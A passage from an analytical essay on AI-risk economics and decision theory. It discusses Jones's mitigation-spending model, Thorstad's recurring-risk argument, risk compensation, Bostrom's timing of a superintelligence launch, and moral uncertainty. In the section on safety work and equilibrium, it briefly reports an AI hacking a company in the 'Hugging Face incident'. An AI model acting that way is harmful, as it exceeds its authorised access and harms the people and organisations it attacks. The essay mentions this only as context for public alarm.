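The last condition is that no other use of the money is close in value. Suppose the funder's staff could work on pandemics instead, for a gain of 5 units. Acting now on AI beats that only if the AI risk is above 10.4%, which lies between the two estimates of 1% and 25%. If those estimates are equally likely, the average risk is 13% and acting now on AI gains 6.3 units. A funder who first learned which estimate was right would work on pandemics at 1% and on AI at 25%, for an average gain of 8.65 units. Learning this first is therefore worth 2.35 units, whereas it would be worth nothing without the pandemic option.

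## How much mitigation is worth buying and how well it works

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much a government should spend on reducing AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones puts little weight on this comparison because nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

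A firmer starting point is the value of a life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But that is the value of removing the whole risk with certainty, and real spending might remove only part of it, or none.

### Jones's model

In the model, a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the baseline case. Jones takes it for granted that AI will be developed (an earlier model of his asks how much risk faster growth would justify). Each year society divides its income between consumption and mitigation. The risk that remains depends on the spending, x:

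remaining risk δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing on mitigation, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Spending reduces only the second term, and each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones derives α from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

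Society should keep spending until the last dollar would do as much good as consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more now. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the risk falls with slightly more spending, V is the value of people's remaining lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The baseline counts only people already alive.

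If even the first dollar is worth more as consumption, the best amount is zero. Jones gives an approximate rule, which is to spend nothing if

ξT × WTP < 1

T is the length of the period in years, so ξT measures how effective spending is over the whole period. WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. With ageing and discounting included, an average American's life after the ten years is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk to it is worth 0.6 years. The product of ξT and WTP is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so some spending is justified.

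| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 50% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
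| Future people count as much as one more present-sized population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk estimate roughly halves the best amount, and doubling it adds about half as much again.

The best budget can be smaller when mitigation is more effective. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the smaller budget still removes 87% of the removable risk, compared with 67% in the 50% case. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20%, the best share is also below 15.8%, because the spending reduces risk so little. Someone who learns only that mitigation works better than they thought therefore can't tell whether to raise or cut the budget.

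Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values for the risk (0% to 2%), the removable share (0% to 100%), ξ (0% to 99%), the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million), and the period (5 to 20 years). On average, the best amount to spend on mitigation was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in nearly all the rest (65.1% of runs). When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, but the best amount was still zero in 12.8% of the runs.

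Those zeros come from runs in which the risk is small, spending can remove little of it (low φ), or spending is ineffective (low ξ). Neither φ nor ξ enters the risk estimate. In the baseline, dividing either one by five brings the best amount to spend down to zero, even though the estimated risk is still 1%.

A shortcut that Jones uses shows the same thing. It multiplies the size of the risk by the value of a life (180 years of consumption) and by the responsiveness of the risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The paper uses 1% for the risk and 0.01 for the responsiveness, while Jones's slides from July 2025 use 0.1% and 0.1. Both give 1.8%, because the slides' risk is ten times lower and their responsiveness ten times higher. The slides end with a list of open questions, including what evidence there is that mitigation spending works.

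### What the recommended budget would buy

The recommended amounts also look too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

This is probably because the model compares the benefit of ten years' spending with only one year's lost consumption. If the cost covers all ten years, T drops out of the rule for zero spending. The baseline product is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. With the other baseline values unchanged, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. A rough recalculation with Jones's ranges suggests that zero would be best in more than four runs out of five, rather than one in three.

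Some government spending may still be worthwhile. Jones's risk function assumes a smooth relationship between spending and safety, based on a guess about what an entire year's GDP would achieve. The first few billion dollars could reduce risk much more than the function implies, because a sensible government would fund the best projects first. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million for each American life, that sum breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.997%. The baseline risk function implies a reduction of a little over 0.001 points, so the first projects would need to be two or three times as effective as it assumes to break even.

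That seems quite likely, but nobody has measured it, so the figure has to come from judgment, like the reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley assume for their package. The conclusion that we should spend something is fairly robust because it requires only a small effect from a modest sum. No particular amount is as well supported, because the right amount depends on how quickly returns diminish once the best projects are funded. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that he could not give the right number, only that it is far larger than current spending.

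A donor who values lives equally across countries could save a life in a poor country for a few thousand dollars, so they would want a much larger reduction in AI risk for the same money.

### The difference an action makes

The size of a risk is weak evidence of how much an action can reduce it. In the comments on *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony proposed estimating the two separately. In harsimony's example, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival, and so does cutting it from 99% to 90%.

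People who are pessimistic about the risk are often pessimistic about solutions as well. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 10% and expects a project to remove a tenth of it. Another, who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, puts the risk at 90% and expects the same project to remove a hundredth of it. The first expects the project to lower the risk by 1 percentage point and the second by 0.9, so the less worried researcher has slightly more reason to fund it.

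### Whether a high risk answers the charge of Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. You are almost certain the stranger is lying. But if the promised benefit is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, which most people find absurd. Critics sometimes say that working on AI safety is like paying the mugger. A common reply is that the comparison fails because the probability of an AI catastrophe is high.

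Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, thinks both sides are wrong. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that the stranger can do it. The stranger replies that 10 bajillion people are affected, and that this cannot be a mugging because the chance of hell is 50%. But the chance that handing over your wallet changes the outcome is still one in a bajillion.

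A 50% chance of a bad outcome is not by itself a good reason to pay, because the decision depends on the chance that paying will prevent that outcome. Someone defending work on AI safety therefore has to argue that the work has a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Thornley believes that it does. The outcome is still open, and most readers are within about four personal connections of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a good reason to put the chance well above one in a bajillion, but that is a very low bar, and Thornley does not estimate the actual chance.

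One commenter replied that people who cite the high risk are usually discussing what a society should do, and assume that a society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley accepted this. It is much safer to assume that the United States government could avert a catastrophe than that a particular reader could. So the reply about high risk works reasonably well for a government but badly for someone choosing a career.

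Another commenter argued that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. The group's effort is plainly worthwhile, so it would be strange to call each person's part in it a Pascal's mugging. But the average can overstate how much the next person to join would contribute, because the first few thousand may already have done the most useful work.

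In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) cautiously draws the line for Pascalian probabilities at one in a million. People routinely guard against dangers at least that unlikely without feeling foolish. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off, although one pilot's practice prevents only a tiny fraction of a crash on average. Astronomers look for asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing collision is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century.

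Lewis also shows why it is hard to design a rule for ignoring small probabilities. Whether a risk is small enough to ignore depends on whether the rule is applied to a single act or to a lifetime of them. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight in a million risk of injury. A rule that ignored chances below ten in a million would permit each crossing, but someone who crossed that way once a day for 60 years would have roughly a one in six chance of being hurt.

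A project can pass this test and still not be worth doing. Lewis accepts that if a risk, or the chance of reducing it, is a thousand times smaller than people thought, work on it is a thousand times less promising. It might then be a worse use of time and money than the alternatives. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits can show this, so there is no need to rule the project out in advance as a Pascal's mugging.

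### When the danger returns every century

The calculations so far treat the value of surviving as fixed. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that this value may depend on the risk, because surviving this century is worth less if humanity will probably perish in the next one.

Thorstad starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth v. The risk of extinction is r in every century, for ever, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk then follows in four steps:

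- The expected value of the future, including this century, is v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r.
- If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. Together these are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r.
- Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r.
- The gain is (f × r) × (v/r), or f × v.

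Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, the same as halving a 2% risk. Halving the larger risk removes more risk, but the expected future it saves is shorter. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth four centuries, whereas at 0.1% it is worth 999.

An action that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk is worth less when the risk is higher. For example, cutting this century's risk by nine points is worth 0.9 centuries if the normal risk per century is 10% (a cut to 1%), but only 0.09 centuries if it is 99% (a cut to 90%).

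A lasting reduction in risk is worth more than a temporary one, but not enormously more when the risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth five ninths of the value of one century. Thorstad also considers the case where each century is more valuable than the last. Mitigation is then worth more at every level of risk, but the increase is largest for people who think the risk is low.

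If the danger is temporary, the value of mitigation depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the risk is r this century and then drops to a much lower level, s. Surviving this century is now worth v/s instead of v/r, so removing a fraction f of the risk gains f × r × v/s. The r no longer cancels, so removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk.

Thorstad's formula gives a more complicated pattern if the dangerous period lasts longer. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life, if the risk later falls to 0.1% per century.

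| Risk per century during the danger | Danger never ends | Danger lasts one century | Danger lasts five centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 50 | 3.2 |

If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the value of mitigation rises with the risk per century up to 20% and then falls, because at 50% humanity will probably not reach safety whatever anyone does now. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for this weekend and the other for a whole year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die before the year ends and might do better to enjoy the time left.

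Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. New technology created it, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Carl Sagan and Ord both hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details in either about how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. More international unity, for example, might lead governments to care about everyone on Earth instead of only their own citizens. The government of a country with 5% of the world's population would then consider reducing the risk at most twenty times as important as before.

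The argument most relevant to AI is that a well-controlled superintelligence might end the danger by managing all the other risks. Thorstad mentions it but sets it aside as too large for the paper. People who believe it have good reason to place a high value on surviving the next few decades. People who expect one dangerous technology after another lack that reason, even if they give the same probability to an AI catastrophe this century. In the 20% row, the same piece of work is 200 times as valuable under the first view as under the second.

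Jones's model has only one dangerous period, so it fits the first view, and the benefit of removing a given share of the risk rises in proportion to the risk. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically important, but his result is no reason to neglect mitigation. Even a tenth of the value of a century of human life is enormous by ordinary standards, and he allows that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today.

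### Measures that might backfire

An action can also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. One way is through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a system is safer. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in a 1975 study that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Training AI models on human feedback makes them more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so more dangerous, models.

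In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell models how a developer responds to other people's safety work. Others do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses C, the capability of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If catastrophe is avoided, the developer gains C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The developer does best on average by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is less than k.

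Suppose k is 1. If S is also 1, the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. If safety researchers raise S to 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At an S of 4, the developer chooses a capability of 3, and the chance falls to 47%. Each increase in S makes the developer better off but survival less likely. Trammell makes a similar point about aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

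Further safety work did eventually make each flight much safer, because there is a limit to what anyone can gain by flying recklessly. The same could happen with AI if extra capability stops being worth much to the developer. A developer also has to be holding back to be able to compensate for better safety. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* thought that AI companies were not showing much restraint and perhaps never would. A company that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to better safety by going faster, so safety work is simply good. Trammell takes no position on how strong the effect is in AI.

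Whether safety research helps may therefore depend on what other measures are in place. If a regulator capped capability at 1 in the example, raising S from 2 to 4 would lift the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Without the cap, the same research would lower it to 47%. A funder who assessed the research without considering other measures could misjudge whether it helps or harms.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post from 2026, describes two other ways safety work can achieve less than it seems to. AI companies have commercial reasons to do some of the work themselves, so a charity that pays for it may only save them money. Successful work may also prevent small accidents that would have alarmed the public and prompted governments to act. The post argues that this matters more since an AI hacked a company in the Hugging Face incident, which made businesses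 and politicians take the risk more seriously.

The post therefore favours work that companies would not do anyway and that leaves warning signs visible, such as political advocacy and research on verifying treaties. It estimates that suppressing warnings does only slight harm, since other people might have prevented the same accidents. The argument also fails once AI systems are able to take over, because an accident could then be the catastrophe itself, and the post's author does not know when that will be. Someone who left a danger in place to alarm politicians would be taking a serious risk that the accident would come too late or that politicians would not respond to it.

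Political measures carry their own risks. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes bad regulation, conflict between great powers, and public campaigns that turn people against the cause. Spreading control of AI widely makes authoritarian rule less likely but misuse more likely. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI safety is a great cause to work on but accepts that his own work may do more harm than good overall.

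The introduction to *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about such effects, goes further and expresses doubt that anyone can weigh them precisely enough to say, without an arbitrary judgment, whether a measure does more good than harm. That seems too pessimistic as a general claim, since a regulator can, for instance, observe and limit a developer's ability to respond to safety work. But the doubt is a fair criticism of anyone who argues directly from a high risk to a particular policy.

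A larger risk estimate doesn't help decide whether to take a measure that might backfire, because it scales up the harm along with the benefit. Suppose the risk is 20%, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a free measure has a 60% chance of halving the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by half. The measure prevents 10 units of expected harm if it works and adds 10 if it backfires, for an average benefit of 2. If the risk were 10% or 30% instead, the average benefit would be 1 or 3 units. The measure would be worth taking either way, so learning the true risk would be worth nothing. Learning in advance whether the measure would backfire would be worth 4 units, because the decision-maker could then use it only when it helps.

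## What is at stake and for whom

Most of the calculations so far have treated a catastrophe as a fixed loss, such as 100 or 1,000 units. That number depends on whose losses count and how much, just as the value of AI's benefits depends on whose gains count and how much. If superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

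### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

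(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97%. If success would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold falls to 33%. At a risk of 50%, launching is better by this measure in the first case and worse in the second. How far medicine could extend life is not a premise in Carlsmith's chain or in any other estimate of the risk, but here it decides the matter.

Average life expectancy can rise even if most people gain nothing. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why everyone, and not just billionaires, would get the longer life. Suppose a tenth of people would get 1,400 years and the rest would still get 40. Average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, so launching would raise the overall average at any risk of catastrophe below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra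 years.

Other commenters objected that whoever controlled the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How long to wait

Launching later may be safer, because researchers can use the time to reduce the risk. But some people will die while they wait. In Bostrom's second model, safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining AI risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to

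launch threshold = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which the AI risk falls. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but it also carries a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an 80% chance of success, which is a loss of two points. The two effects roughly cancel at this level of risk, and the exact threshold is 19%.

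The table gives the launch threshold and the best delay for several starting risks.

| Share of AI risk removed each year | Launch threshold | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
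| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety work favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50%, waiting is pointless when safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, and a wait of less than two years is enough when it removes 90%. The longest wait at that starting risk comes when safety work removes 10% a year.

The current risk affects how long it takes to reach the threshold but not the threshold itself. If someone reran the model every year, the risk would be lower each time, so the delay would not stay the same and postpone the launch forever. One commenter had worried that it would.

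In these results, a year of life has the same value whenever it comes. A discount rate of 3% a year adds 0.03 to the denominator of the formula. Without safety progress, this lowers the threshold from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. If progress is fast, the discount hardly matters because the wait is short.

Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year. The best delay then depends on value judgments as follows:

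- With no discounting, launch now.
- With a 3% discount rate, wait 29 years.
- With the same discount rate, but with life after a successful launch twice as good as life today, launch now.
- If each extra year is also worth less to people who already expect a long life, wait about four years.

Neither the risk nor the rate of progress changed. The judgment that life would be twice as good rests partly on a prediction, but two people could expect the same future and still disagree about how much better life would be.

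The best launch date also varies from person to person. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the undiscounted formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy have less to lose from a failed launch. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually launch earlier. It might launch later if it thought people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of poor health and loss of independence, which better medicine could cure.

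Ordinary medical progress also affects what should be done, although it isn't part of an estimate of AI risk. Bostrom thinks that if doctors were about to slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, since most people would live to see the launch. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a fair criticism because his paper examines many rates of safety progress in detail. Bostrom replied that anti-ageing research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

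In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause before deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system, so the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment. He also adds imperfect tests of how dangerous the system is. In one scenario, with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, with AGI available now, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

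The tests are worth having in both scenarios if only existing people count, because an earlier launch can save more of them than the extra risk would be expected to kill. Someone who cared mainly about future generations would also want the tests but would use the results differently.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's earlier work focused on the view that everyone who might ever live counts. In 2003 he calculated that, on this view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million. A delay of a few decades is trivial by comparison, unless another disaster strikes in the meantime.

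The risk of other disasters therefore limits how long waiting is worthwhile. Suppose these disasters carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. If the future is long enough, all that matters is the chance that humanity reaches it. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each year of safety work lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the work removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, waiting remains worthwhile until that risk falls to about 1%.

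Most people probably hold a view between the two. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. The table compares four views, all with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year. The last row uses the assumptions about other disasters just described.

| Who counts | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
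| People alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive today, with a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 15% |
| People alive today, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 29 years | 0.9% |

The sacrifice in the third row cuts the chance of extinction by two thirds and still leaves people with a life expectancy of about 1,000 years. So a small departure from Bostrom's starting point greatly changes his answer.

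The last row depends on the future being both long and safe. If the danger returns every century, as Thorstad suspects, surviving this century is worth much less.

Commenters argued about which view is closer to how governments behave. One said policy analysis should not be indifferent to human extinction, and pointed out that rules on climate change and nuclear waste protect people not yet born. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave debts to later ones. The critic agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and it makes the third row a better guide to public policy than the first or the last, although the 10% is arbitrary.

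### Growth against extinction

AI could bring faster economic growth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept for that growth. In his main model, AI either raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, but society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the technology.

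The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount, without limit. Well-being has an upper limit if γ is above 1. At a γ of 2, for example, each doubling of consumption halves the remaining distance to that limit.

Jones sets the scale so that a year of life for an average American is worth six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, this puts well-being today at 6 and the maximum at 7. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway.

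The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 10%. If well-being is nearly logarithmic in consumption, society should adopt the AI for the growth alone. If γ is 2 or 3, society should refuse the AI even if it offered infinite consumption, but should accept it if it would also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. Longer lives don't lose value as extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as the risk.

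In a simpler version of the model, where risk builds up while the AI is running, the risk estimate can matter just as much. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, and well-being is logarithmic, society should run it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold over that time, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. At a yearly risk of 2% instead, society should not run the AI at all. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ at 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

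Giving more weight to the future can push the acceptable risk in either direction. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones explains why with a simple case. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk to achieve that doubling.

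Jones compares adopting AI now with never having it, so this need not contradict the case for long delays. He notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better. Someone who cares about the distant future could then get most of the benefit later, with a much smaller chance of losing everything.

### Is a longer life expectancy enough?

Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse.

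Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter objected to this equivalence by imagining a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and extends the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years. Under the launch-or-never model, this deal is worth as much as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the launch, because the survivors could rebuild.

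Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The later models include some of what the first omits. He also suggested that killing people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same, and that some people object to the deal's unequal outcomes.

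The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk is still 32%. So the corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity.

Bostrom's reply is convincing about the 97% figure, since a statement about life expectancy can be true without settling what anyone should do. But the paper's abstract also says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is a claim about what to accept and depends on the premise that only existing people count.

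In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom's analysis considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being instead of their preferences. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children and parents, which he thinks roughly cancel out, but his analysis leaves out concern for future generations. Häggström doubts an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

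Bostrom had answered similar objections in the forum discussion. He does not endorse the view that counts only existing people as the whole truth, but treats it as one party in a "moral parliament", where several moral views share the decision. He thinks it useful to work out separately what each view implies. He compared the question of who should decide to that of a patient considering surgery, who presumably makes the final choice but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks.

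This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. Someone who thinks that nobody may risk other people's lives without their agreement will reject a launch whether the risk is 5% or 50%, however many years of life it is expected to add. For that person, whether most people have agreed matters more than a better estimate of the risk.

### Learning about a moral premise

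No experiment can show whether future people count as much as those alive today. Analysts can still apply the formula for the value of information to the question, with some difficulty.

Suppose a government is choosing between launching superintelligence now and waiting. Launching now gains 10 units compared with waiting if only existing people count, and loses 100 if future people count too. The government is 30% confident that future people count. Launching would lose 23 units on average (70% × 10 − 30% × 100), so the government waits. Learning the truth before deciding would be worth 7 units on average, because the government would launch in the 70% of cases where doing so gains 10 units and wait in the rest.

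A good argument or a new example may change how confident someone is, though nobody can provide certainty. Launching becomes the better choice if the government's confidence that future people count falls below about 9%. If a year of study is equally likely to leave that confidence at 5% or 55%, the study is worth 2.25 units, because at 5% the government would launch and gain 4.5 units on average. If the study could move the government only to 15% or 45%, it would be worth nothing, because the government would not launch in either case.

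Nobody can check how accurate a moral study is, because there is no record of how often past moral arguments were right, as there is for a geologist's surveys. A government might therefore change its mind because of a clever speaker rather than a good reason.

The two moral views also need a common scale. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that the right way to act under moral uncertainty depends partly on whether rival theories can be compared on such a scale. The example assumed that they can, with 10 units at stake on one view and 100 on the other. If 10 units were at stake on both, a government with 30% confidence in the view that counts future people would launch instead of waiting, for an average gain of 4 units. If that view counted every life that might ever be lived, its stakes would be so large that even a tiny confidence in it would determine the choice.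 The government therefore has to choose a scale before it can work out what moral research is worth, and that choice is itself partly moral.

How much the moral question matters depends on facts such as the rate of safety progress. At a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the recommended wait is 8 months under one view and 29 years under the other. If progress is 90% a year and the other assumptions stay the same, the waits are 1.3 and 2.7 years. A government that expected such fast progress could leave the moral question open for more than a year, because the recommended wait is at least that long under either view.

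What people value is also partly a factual question that surveys can help answer. One commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. This does not show that they would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a longer life. A government that wanted to follow its citizens' values could ask them directly how much of their own life expectancy they would give up for future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, changing the answer from nothing to a tenth moves the best launch date by about ten years.

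## When the same probability calls for different measures

People who agree about the probability of a catastrophe, and about how bad it would be, may still need to act differently. Suppose the houses in a neighbourhood have, on average, a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A buyer who knows only this might pay for expensive insurance. The buyer then learns that an electrician called Smith did faulty work on some of the houses. Those have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. If Smith wired about 18% of the houses, the average is still 10%, but the buyer should now first find out who wired theirs. The owner of a Smith house should rewire it or sell it, while the other owners can do without the expensive insurance.

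The example comes from the forum author Froolow, who argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022, written as Bates) that estimates of AI risk hide a similar mixture.

### Safe and dangerous worlds

Bates asked 42 people, recruited from websites where AI risk is a common topic, to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain of premises. This version assumes someone will invent AGI and adds a step to exclude catastrophes people cause on purpose. The average answers to the six steps were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to about 19%.

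Multiplying averages leaves out how much the answers differ. To include the differences, Bates built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one person's answer to each of the six steps at random and multiplying the answers. A low answer to any step keeps the product low, however high the other answers are, because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%.

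The artificial forecasts were therefore very uneven:

- A third put the risk below 1%, and more than half put it below 3%.
- 7.6% put it above 35%.
- The ordinary average was 9.65%.
- Another kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

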